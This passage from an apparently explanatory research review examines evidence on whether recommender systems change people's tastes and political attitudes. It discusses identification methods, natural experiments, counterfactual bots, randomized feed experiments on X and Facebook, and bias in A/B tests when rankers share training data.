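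If the table came from people who had never used a recommender, and their tastes happened to follow a pattern of strength 2.22, the formula would still reduce that strength to 0.8 and count the difference as feedback. The separation therefore comes from the assumptions about the recommender, not from the data.

The method worked well on simulated ratings from a recommender much like the one in the model. On real data, Sinha and colleagues estimated the share of ratings that a recommender had affected. The results are mostly in a plausible order:

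- 4% and 5% for two sets of joke ratings that they describe as free of feedback;
- 27% for Netflix;
- 28% to 38% for three datasets from the film site MovieLens, with the highest share in the largest dataset.

In a music experiment, the estimate was 15% for listeners who could see how often others had downloaded each song, but still 11% for listeners who couldn't, so the percentages can't be taken literally. Ratings of beer and wine scored higher than ratings of food, which surprised Sinha and colleagues. They suggest that people may respond similarly to features such as a wine's age. If so, tastes that people share for reasons other than recommendations can raise the score too. Indian films on Netflix also tended to score high, which Sinha and colleagues had expected because immigrants might use recommendations to find films from home. But the high scores could equally reflect a taste for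 Indian films that those viewers already shared.

### Working back to the first taste

Both methods described so far assume that tastes stay fixed. Dean and Morgenstern let tastes change, and ask whether a platform can work out a user's initial taste when every item it shows to learn that taste also changes it.

Suppose tastes have two dimensions, cooking and sport, and a user starts at (0.6, 0.8). The platform shows a pure cooking video, and the user rates it 0.6. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule with a step size of 0.1, the video turns the user's taste slightly towards cooking, so the user would rate a pure sport video 0.77 next instead of 0.80. If the rule is known, the platform can reverse this change and recover the original 0.80.

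In general, the initial taste $p_0$ is *locally* identifiable if the items shown span the whole space of tastes, which takes at least as many items as there are dimensions. Any other starting point close enough to $p_0$ would then have produced different ratings, although one further away might have produced the same ones. If a platform showed this user only cooking videos, it could not tell whether they loved or hated sport, because (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would always produce the same ratings. A recommender that quickly settles on what a user likes therefore collects poor data for identifying their initial taste.

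The result also requires noiseless ratings and a platform that knows every item's position and how impressionable the user is. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work. In the example, the drift changed the second rating by only 0.03, which the ordinary variation in people's ratings could easily hide.

Choosing the wrong rule would be a more serious problem. If tastes are fixed, the rating of 0.77 for sport was also the user's initial rating. If they follow the mere-exposure rule with the same step size, the initial rating was 0.86, because one cooking video would have reduced it by a tenth. The same two ratings could therefore mean that the user's liking for sport fell by 0.03, fell by 0.09 or stayed the same. More varied data might rule out some of these explanations, but the platform would still have to choose which rules to consider.

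### Sudden crowds on Amazon

Natural experiments avoid such models by using events that changed what people saw for reasons unrelated to their tastes. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) uses them to estimate how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations led to products that people would have visited without them. For example, someone looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat that they would have searched for anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this a *convenience click*.

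They looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. The second condition matters because publicity for one product often increases interest in the others too. For example, when the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, some viewers may have gone looking for his earlier books.

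Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. A surge brings 400 extra visitors and 12 extra clicks. Nothing suggests that the newcomers already wanted the recommended products, so the method treats all their clicks as caused by the recommendations. The causal click rate is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\Delta\,\text{clicks}}{\Delta\,\text{visits}} = \frac{12}{400} = 3\%.$$

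At that rate, the recommendations cause at most three of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other nine are convenience clicks.

The actual results were close to these invented figures. The data covered 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing between September 2013 and May 2014. In that data, 4,314 surges met the conditions. The causal click rate was about 3%, so at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them. Recommendations accounted for about 30% of product views, so they caused roughly 8% of views. That is consistent with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site in 2012, in which recommendations increased page views per user by 5% to 9%.

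The estimate assumes that people who arrive in a surge respond to recommendations as regular visitors do. Sharma and colleagues found that surges were more common for ebooks and popular products, and brought in more people with a strong interest in the product's category. Requiring steady traffic to the recommended products also tended to select less interesting products, which would make recommendations look less influential. The study covers only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which were the same for every visitor.

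The 75% of clicks classed as convenience clicks may not all have come from old tastes. The method estimates whether someone would have found the hat without today's recommendation. If they would have searched for it because Amazon had been recommending winter clothes to them for weeks, their click would still count as a convenience click. The surge changes exposure for a day, so it cannot undo the effects of earlier recommendations on what people want.

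### Accounts that follow the recommendations

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to build a comparison for each user. They started with the browsing records of a US panel of 87,988 people and chose viewing histories from centrists and from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules, either always playing the top suggestion in the sidebar or picking at random from the sidebar or the homepage.

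On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{user}} - y^{\text{alg}},$$

the partisanship of what the person watched minus that of what a rule-following account watched. They conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

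In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watches. Far-right recommendations practically vanished from their sidebars after 30 to 40 of these videos, but a few remained on their homepages even after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in early 2023 led people towards extreme videos whenever they followed its suggestions. It is much weaker evidence about where their tastes came from. Automated accounts have no tastes to change, so the design leaves out the preference loop. The real histories come from people who had already been using YouTube's recommendations. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right news, that taste would influence their next 60 videos, and the formula would count it as their own preference.

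The same difficulty affects a finding about bursts of far-right viewing. People who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more partisan material than accounts that had the same history but then followed recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences had changed, rather than that YouTube had started recommending more such videos. But a recommendation may have started the burst, and watching the burst may have changed their preferences.

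The evidence is also limited because the accounts compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and the panel covered only desktop computers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to the years before 2019, when YouTube made large changes to its recommender.

### Asking people

People can also describe their tastes in their own words, and recent language models have made such descriptions much more useful to recommenders. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that these descriptions could compete with rating histories for users who had rated very little. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026), a workshop paper, found that predictions from written profiles were substantially better than those from a standard method based on other users' behaviour when histories were short, and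 remained competitive as histories grew. Combining written profiles with behavioural data worked best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

When a profile was written matters more than how well it predicts someone's choices. Someone who came to love jazz through a streaming service will write that they love jazz, and that profile will predict their choices very well without recording their old tastes. A profile written on someone's first day cannot reflect the service's influence, while one written five years later may reflect a lot of it. Recommenders that take written requests could collect dated descriptions of users' tastes as they go. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), for example, describes a method for ranking items by both engagement and what users ask for.

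Asking people about their preferences can also help create the preferences it is supposed to measure. Li et al. (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview people with open-ended questions. For recommending content, the interviews were more informative than prompts or examples that people wrote themselves, and participants said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often know too little about a subject to have complete preferences, and that AI agents should help them form some. Helping people form preferences may be useful in a shopping assistant, but a researcher trying to identify old tastes would want to avoid it.

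Ratings have a better-documented problem, which is that predicted ratings influence them. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised experiments in which people saw a predicted rating before giving their own. When researchers raised or lowered the prediction by one star, people's ratings moved by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television shows, songs and jokes, even when people had just watched or heard the item and so had little need to rely on memory.

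The effect makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If someone would have given a film three stars but sees a prediction of four, they will give it about 3.35 on average. The measured error is then 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the higher rating enters the data for the next model. The error falls because the prediction changed the rating, but a platform that checked its predictions against users' ratings would think the model had learned their tastes.

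It is less clear whether people's tastes change or only their answers. In one set of experiments, participants could buy songs at a price they named. Raising the predicted rating by one star increased what they would pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first. So the effect extends beyond the ratings people give to what they will pay. But a change in taste would have to last, and Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has checked whether the effect lasts for a day or a month.

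Graphical displays of predicted ratings reduced the effect, but none of the seven displays tested removed it. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on later ratings, so they are a safer choice for a platform that wants to know what its users think. Such lists could still change tastes, because these experiments tested only a single set of recommendations, while the effects of mere exposure and satiation build up over many.

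The best record of an old taste is one that a person gave before seeing any predictions. A platform could ask new users to describe what they like, and ask again a year later without showing them their first answers. Comparing the two descriptions would show whether their stated tastes had changed. To attribute a change to the recommender, the platform would also need answers from similar people who had spent the year using a different recommender.

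## Do experiments show that recommenders change tastes and attitudes?

When researchers randomly assign people to different rankers, the groups start with the same tastes on average, so any later difference between them must come from the rankers or from chance. Researchers have run such experiments, mostly about politics, on X, on Facebook and Instagram, and on an imitation of YouTube. They measure opinions, feelings about the other party, and what people watch or follow, only some of which are preferences.

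### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

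Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be very small or about twice the estimates. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), so the result doesn't depend on selecting a few questions whose answers happened to change.

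Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in partisanship or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on any of the political attitudes. The raw averages at the end of the experiment show the pattern:

| Feed before, then during the experiment | Shares Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view |
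|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout differ noticeably from the other groups. Those who switched the algorithm on ended up close to its long-standing users, and those who switched it off stayed close to them. This is what one would expect if the algorithm had shifted its long-standing users before the experiment began and the shift had lasted. But the people in the top two rows had chosen a different feed from those in the bottom two, so the match could be a coincidence.

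The asymmetry is probably not due to chance. Switching off had an estimated effect on the combined index of 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal of the 0.12 effect.

### Why switching it off can miss the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the effect to the algorithm changing whom people follow. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, posts by political activists were 27% more likely, and posts by news organisations were 58% less likely. By the end of the experiment, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

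Following an account has a lasting effect, because its posts appear in the chronological feed too. A browser extension recorded what some participants would see in each feed, whichever one they were using. Conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who hadn't. There was no such difference before the experiment.

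Suppose someone follows 40 accounts, and the algorithm leads them to follow ten political activists as well. If all 50 accounts post equally often, these activists now write a fifth of the posts in the person's chronological feed. This person would still see those posts after switching the algorithm off, whereas someone who had never used it would not.

Let $A(\text{past}, \text{present})$ be people's average attitude, given whether the algorithm was on in the past and whether it is on now. The two experiments measure

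$$\begin{aligned}\text{switching on:}\quad & A(\text{off},\text{on}) - A(\text{off},\text{off}),\\ \text{switching off:}\quad & A(\text{on},\text{off}) - A(\text{on},\text{on}).\end{aligned}$$

The full effect of using the algorithm, past and present, is $A(\text{on},\text{on}) - A(\text{off},\text{off})$. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off measures $A(\text{on},\text{on}) - A(\text{on},\text{off})$ instead, because past use has already affected everyone in it. If the effect of past use lasts completely, these two terms are equal and the experiment shows no effect, however large the full effect is.

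The evidence for this account is incomplete. No participant had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again. The newly exposed people answered the final survey while still assigned to the algorithmic feed, so the evidence that attitudes persist comes from the long-standing users. The evidence on follows is also thin. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, and a gap of 3.7 percentage points between two halves of that group amounts to about ten people. Opinions may also last without new follows, since people usually keep their opinion of a president after changing a feed setting.

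Another problem is that the 24% had selected themselves. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so they had chosen the other one, and many had presumably tried the algorithm and disliked it. They were slightly older, more likely to have been to college (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Random assignment makes the effect of switching the algorithm on credible for these people, but comparing it with the effect of switching the algorithm off means comparing two different kinds of user.

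Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's background, and the asymmetry remained. They also used people's backgrounds to predict who would choose the chronological feed. The effects didn't vary significantly with this predicted choice, although they did with the actual one. These checks make it less likely that age or education explains the asymmetry, but they can't rule out a trait that nobody measured. People with a strong desire for control, for example, might avoid the algorithm and also react more strongly to it when they have to use it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

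The direction of the shift may be specific to the platform and the year. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative in this context. Elsewhere, the same kind of ranking might push people the other way. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the effect, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

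### Taking content away

The best-known null results come from Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But over three months, the change had no significant effect on political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

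This experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it could have missed a shift that had already happened. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, made a similar objection when the results came out. She argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups, which would have flooded their feeds (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The X experiment supports this objection but can't show that the same thing happened on Facebook.

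The accounts people already followed are a weaker explanation for the other Meta results, because those experiments reduced what people saw from them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted every post from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Among 23,377 users, the average share of content from such sources was 36% in the treated group and 54% in the control group. After up to three months, none of eight attitude measures had detectably changed. In another experiment (Princeton SPIA, 2023), a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw much less political news, but their political attitudes did not detectably change either. If Facebook had polarised these people earlier, their attitudes must have persisted even when they saw much less of the content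 that produced them.

A more selective experiment did find an effect. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X normally for three days and then had a week of treatment.

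Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In a group of 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half, which reduced their exposure to those posts by 91%. The day after the experiment, the treated half felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did (0.2 to 4.1). Among another 529 people, seeing more hostile posts made the treated half 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the US parties.

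Taking content away can change attitudes, at least briefly. The kind of content targeted may explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect and the Facebook experiment didn't. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including posts that had nothing to do with politics, and only about 7% of what the typical user saw was political. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who saw a lot of politics (32% of the posts they viewed) and removed the most hostile political posts.

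It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Surveys inside the feed showed that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, but these emotional effects were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. The effect on warmth was still there a day later, and Piccardi and colleagues did not test beyond that. Some of it may be a passing reaction to recent posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found such reactions to individual tweets. Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side than tweets from a chronological feed did.

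### Watching, knowing and wanting

A recommender can change what people watch without changing what they want. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like website for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). In three of their four experiments, people saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four options taken from YouTube's own recommendations. The balanced recommender offered two videos on the same side as the one just watched, and the slanted recommender offered three.

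Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side. With the slanted recommender, conservatives chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than with the balanced one, and liberals chose 6 points more. If people had picked at random from the slanted recommendations, their first choice would have matched the side of the opening video 75% of the time, and their next three would have matched it 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% of the time. The average is about 62%, which is 12 points above the 50% expected with the balanced recommender. The change in viewing was therefore no larger than the change in recommendations could produce by itself. In De Pasquale and colleagues' equations, this effect on what people do now works through $g$ and requires no change in taste through $f$.

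The new follows on X are ambiguous for a similar reason. People can't follow an account they have never come across, so the algorithm may have introduced some of them to activists they would have liked all along. Past exposure would then affect their later feeds through the accounts they follow, even if their tastes stayed the same.

What people know can also change separately. Giwon Bahg, Vladimir Sloutsky and Brandon Turner studied this in "Algorithmic Personalization of Information Can Cause Inaccurate Generalization and Overconfidence" (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2025), using a subject on which nobody could already have an opinion. Their 346 participants had to learn to recognise types of invented, crystal-like aliens, each with six features hidden behind grey boxes. According to SciTechDaily, some participants had to look at every feature, while others could choose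 which to uncover and an algorithm selected the aliens they were most likely to explore.

The participants with the algorithm looked at fewer features and kept returning to the same ones. They often misclassified new aliens, and were more confident when wrong than when right. Existing preferences about the aliens can't explain this, although people may have brought general habits, such as looking at the same spot first. Only one of the two conditions let people skip features, so measuring how much of the problem comes from the algorithm would require a group that could skip features but had no personalisation. The experiment measured knowledge and confidence, so it provides little evidence about preferences. It does show that a person, like the ranker that never gives video B a third showing, can draw firm conclusions from a narrow sample.

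Of all the outcomes in these experiments, the policy priorities on X come closest to preferences, because people were ranking what mattered to them. Warmth towards the other party is also a value judgement, but about a group of people rather than something a recommender could show. Views on the Trump investigations combine values with beliefs about what the investigators did. The models of Jiang, Dean and others describe a taste for one kind of content over another. None of these outcomes is a taste of that kind, and none of the main results comes from testing for one, such as by offering both groups the same items afterwards.

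### How much can a null result exclude?

Liu and colleagues found little effect on opinions. They recruited 8,883 people across all their experiments and measured policy attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The three experiments with a choice of videos could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. Slanted recommendations had a significant effect only in the third experiment. There, they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the top of the confidence interval was 0.04, which would be equivalent to 16% of them moving one step in the conservative direction on every five-point question.

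The survey could detect persuasion. With slanted recommendations, moderates whose first video was conservative ended up slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, and whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level made no detectable difference. These results are good evidence against large, immediate effects on opinions about these two issues. But the average viewing session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

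The Facebook experiment could also have missed an effect about as large as the one on X, which would be large enough to matter. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. In the X experiment, which measured different attitudes, the algorithm's effect was 0.12 on the combined index and between 0.08 and 0.12 on its three parts.

Small effects can also build up. If a feed moved people's attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations a month, the shift after three months would be 0.06, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. After five years at the same rate, it would be 1.2, a very large shift. There is no evidence that attitudes drift so steadily, and satiation or competing influences might stop the drift much earlier. A three-month experiment can't show whether the effect would keep growing or level off.

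An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, repeated cooking videos might leave the average taste for cooking unchanged while people who mildly like it and people who mildly dislike it move further apart. Political experiments can partly avoid this problem by asking how people feel about the other side, or by analysing liberals and conservatives separately, as Liu and colleagues did. For cooking or jazz, where people aren't already divided into sides, researchers could check whether tastes had become more spread out.

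Finally, these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while nearly everyone else kept their usual feeds. If X switched its algorithm off for everyone, each user's friends would also see and share different posts, and activists who had relied on the algorithm for an audience might post less or write differently. If X later switched it back on, the ranker would learn from different behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that their design holds the supply of videos largely fixed, although creators respond to what gets watched. A null result for a few thousand people therefore can't rule out an effect from changing the ranker for everyone, and the effect on X might be larger or smaller if the whole platform switched.

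## Do experiments show recommenders learning from the behaviour they caused?

The experiments on X and Meta's platforms measured how different feeds affect people. To study how people's behaviour affects recommendations, researchers have to change what some users do and then check whether the system starts recommending different things. Few experiments have done this on a working platform, and the most striking one was originally meant to get people to go to bed.

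### A reminder to go to sleep

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) study a campaign on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. For eight days in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to these clips' scores for a random tenth of its users. The bonus didn't guarantee that a clip would appear, and it ended for each user once one had appeared.

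Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 controls. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the controls. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Night use was still 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Overall use remained a little under 1% higher for six weeks, though these later estimates are only about twice their standard errors.

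Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to find out that they liked it. In their model, the platform has an estimate $m_0$ of a user's taste for such content, while the true taste is $\theta$. New evidence moves the estimate to $(1-\omega)m_0 + \omega\theta$, where $\omega$ is closer to 1 when the evidence is more informative. Changing the feed is costly, so the platform does it only if the estimate moves far enough:

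$$\omega\,|\theta - m_0| > \Delta.$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true taste is 0.6 and the threshold $\Delta$ is 0.1. Ordinary use, with $\omega = 0.1$, moves the estimate by only 0.04, so the feed doesn't change. If reactions to a reminder raise $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2. The platform then shows more celebrity content and keeps doing so after the campaign.

### Could one clip do that?

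The effect is very large for such a small change. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so over eight days the bonus added roughly one reminder for every 20,000 videos in the treated group's feeds. If the campaign affected people only through those reminders, the whole effect must come from the 16% of users who saw one because of the bonus. Luo and colleagues estimate that these users spent 93% more time on the app at night and 13.5% more overall, or about 15 extra minutes a day.

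The 93% figure is somewhat misleading because it compares the increase with average night use across all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night. Compared with the average among those who did, the increase is about 60%. The true figure is probably lower still, because the heaviest night users had the most chances to see a reminder.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because the two groups had used the app equally before the campaign and the estimate for night use is about 15 times its standard error. The groups also didn't differ in how much they watched live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. A single clip could have a large effect if the system reacts strongly to one full viewing and each new recommendation then leads to another. But an unintended side effect of how the platform applied the bonus might also explain the result, and a result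 this surprising needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

### A hidden taste, a new taste or a later bedtime

If the system had discovered that people liked celebrities, one would expect celebrity videos to gain the most. They didn't.

| Category | Share of control group's recommendations | Change in share, campaign week | Change in share, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
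| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The changes are relative, so after the campaign, celebrity content rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04%. In a feed of 400 videos a day, that is one more celebrity video every three weeks. Even if the whole increase went to the 16% of users the bonus had reached, they would each have seen only one more every three or four days.

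Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that gained were mostly ones that fans of celebrity content were already seeing before the campaign. They take this as evidence that the system updated its estimates of people's tastes more broadly. But the system also uses the time of day to score videos. If late-night feeds contain more games and anime, people who stay up later will see more of both, whatever the system has learned about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help test this.

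People also watched a larger proportion of the videos recommended to them in 30 of the 38 categories. Better matching could explain this, but so could a general increase in people's interest in the app. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out the second explanation, but they consider it less likely because live-stream viewing didn't rise.

They also expected the system to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. They divided users into five groups by past exposure and measured how much the celebrity share of their recommendations changed during the campaign. The share rose by 1.1% in the second-highest group, 1.7% in the third-highest and 0.6% in the two lowest, and barely changed in the highest. This matches their prediction, but none of the differences from the highest group is statistically significant.

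The data therefore don't show whether the campaign revealed a hidden taste or created a new one. The model can't settle this either, since it assumes $\theta$ never changes. Some people may also have got used to going to bed later, without any change in what they like to watch.

If the system learned something about celebrity videos in general from the treated users' reactions, the control group's recommendations would have changed too, shrinking the gap between the groups. Luo and colleagues argue that this effect was small, because only a tenth of users were treated and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history, but they don't measure it. Their comparison is therefore best at detecting what the system learned about particular people, and could miss most of what it learned about videos.

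### When both groups train the same model

The same complication affects ordinary A/B tests, because platforms usually put both groups' data into one log and train both rankers on it. Each ranker's measured performance then depends partly on data the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

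The two videos from the start of the report, A with a click rate of 50% and B with 60%, show how badly this can go. Suppose each ranker estimates one click rate per video across all users and shows the video with the higher estimate. The old ranker is stuck showing A, while the new one picks a video at random in one showing out of ten. With enough data, the new ranker shows B 95% of the time, for a click rate of 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 50% = 59.5%.

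| Training data | Old ranker | New ranker | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logs | 50% | 59.5% | +9.5 points |
| Shared log | 60% | 59.5% | −0.5 points |

With a shared log, the old ranker learns from the new one's random showings that B is better, and then shows B every time. It benefits from the exploration without showing videos at random itself. A platform that trusted this test would keep the old ranker, which would do well with A and B but could get stuck on a worse video again when new videos arrived.

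*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It defines an algorithm's loss as the expected number of clicks it misses compared with always showing the best item. When an algorithm that never explores runs alone, its loss is proportional to the number of rounds, $T$. When it shares data with one that explores sensibly, its total loss stays below a fixed limit. The exploring algorithm's true advantage is therefore proportional to $T$, but in a test with shared data the algorithm that never explores comes out ahead, by a margin that grows only like $\log T$. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the test still identifies the better one.

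Li and colleagues suggest detecting the first case by moving more users to the apparent winner in stages. If average performance across both groups falls, the apparent winner was probably relying on the other algorithm's data. In the example, each increase in the old ranker's traffic would leave fewer random showings from which to learn about the next new video.

Shared data can also make the old ranker look worse than it is. In simulations with 400,000 samples, *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) compared a model that used one feature of each user with a model that used two. Training both on a combined log reduced the one-feature model's click rate for as long as the test ran, while separate logs avoided the problem. For example, a new ranker might use age to show cartoons only to children, who love them. The old ranker, which doesn't use age, would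 learn from the shared log that cartoons get a lot of clicks and start recommending them to adults.

### Evidence of leakage between countries

These results come from proofs and simulations, but Brennan and colleagues also found signs of leakage on a large commercial platform. The platform assigned whole countries to one of two recommenders, and the new one promoted recently published content. In the control countries, where the recommender's rules hadn't changed, engagement with recent content tended to rise more if users' tastes were similar to those in the treated countries. This is probably because the shared system learned from clicks in the treated countries which new items were good.

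This is more direct evidence of learning than the sleep campaign provides, because the control users had received no promotion that could change their habits. It is still a correlation across countries, which could also arise if similar countries share fashions or their users send each other videos. Shared fashions should have produced the same pattern among the treated countries, but the correlation there was close to zero.

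### Keeping the data apart

The obvious remedy is to train each ranker only on its own group's data, but then both have less to learn from. In the simplest version of Brennan and colleagues' model, let $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ be the value to either algorithm of data produced by the old and the new one, and let $w$ measure how much each user's recommendations depend on other people's data. In a test with two equal groups,

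$$\text{bias with a shared log} \approx w(\gamma_0 - \gamma_1), \qquad \text{bias with separate logs} \approx \tfrac{w}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_1).$$

Separating the logs removes only half the bias here, because each algorithm learns from half as many people as it would after a full launch. An algorithm that produces very useful data loses more from this than the algorithm it is tested against does.

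Another option is to assign each group of similar users to the same side of the test, so that little useful information crosses between the two sides. A third design divides the items as well as the users. In a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three designs reduced the bias, and dividing both users and items reduced it most. Grouping users reduced it least, but didn't introduce a new error by reducing the amount of data.

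Platforms can also share data selectively. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) trains a separate model to predict which group each record came from, and weights the records by its predictions when training each ranker. In simulations, this method had lower bias and variance than other methods.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for online advertising. A new model trains on one of the old model's records only if the new model would have chosen a similar ad at a similar price. In simulation, the paper compared versions of the new model with one trained on data from a world without the old model. On a measure where zero means identical behaviour, sharing all of the old model's records scored 6.61, sharing none scored 0.80, and sharing only the 22% on which both models chose the same ad scored 0.51.

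Their live test is much less convincing. It compared the versions for three days on one advertiser. The reference model's average cost per click was 19.58, compared with 9.73 for the version that shared everything and 20.02 for the best filter. But the 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 13 to 32 for the reference model and 6 to 20 for full sharing. The version that shared nothing was also far from the reference, at 10.74, so noise or a shortage of data may explain much of the difference.

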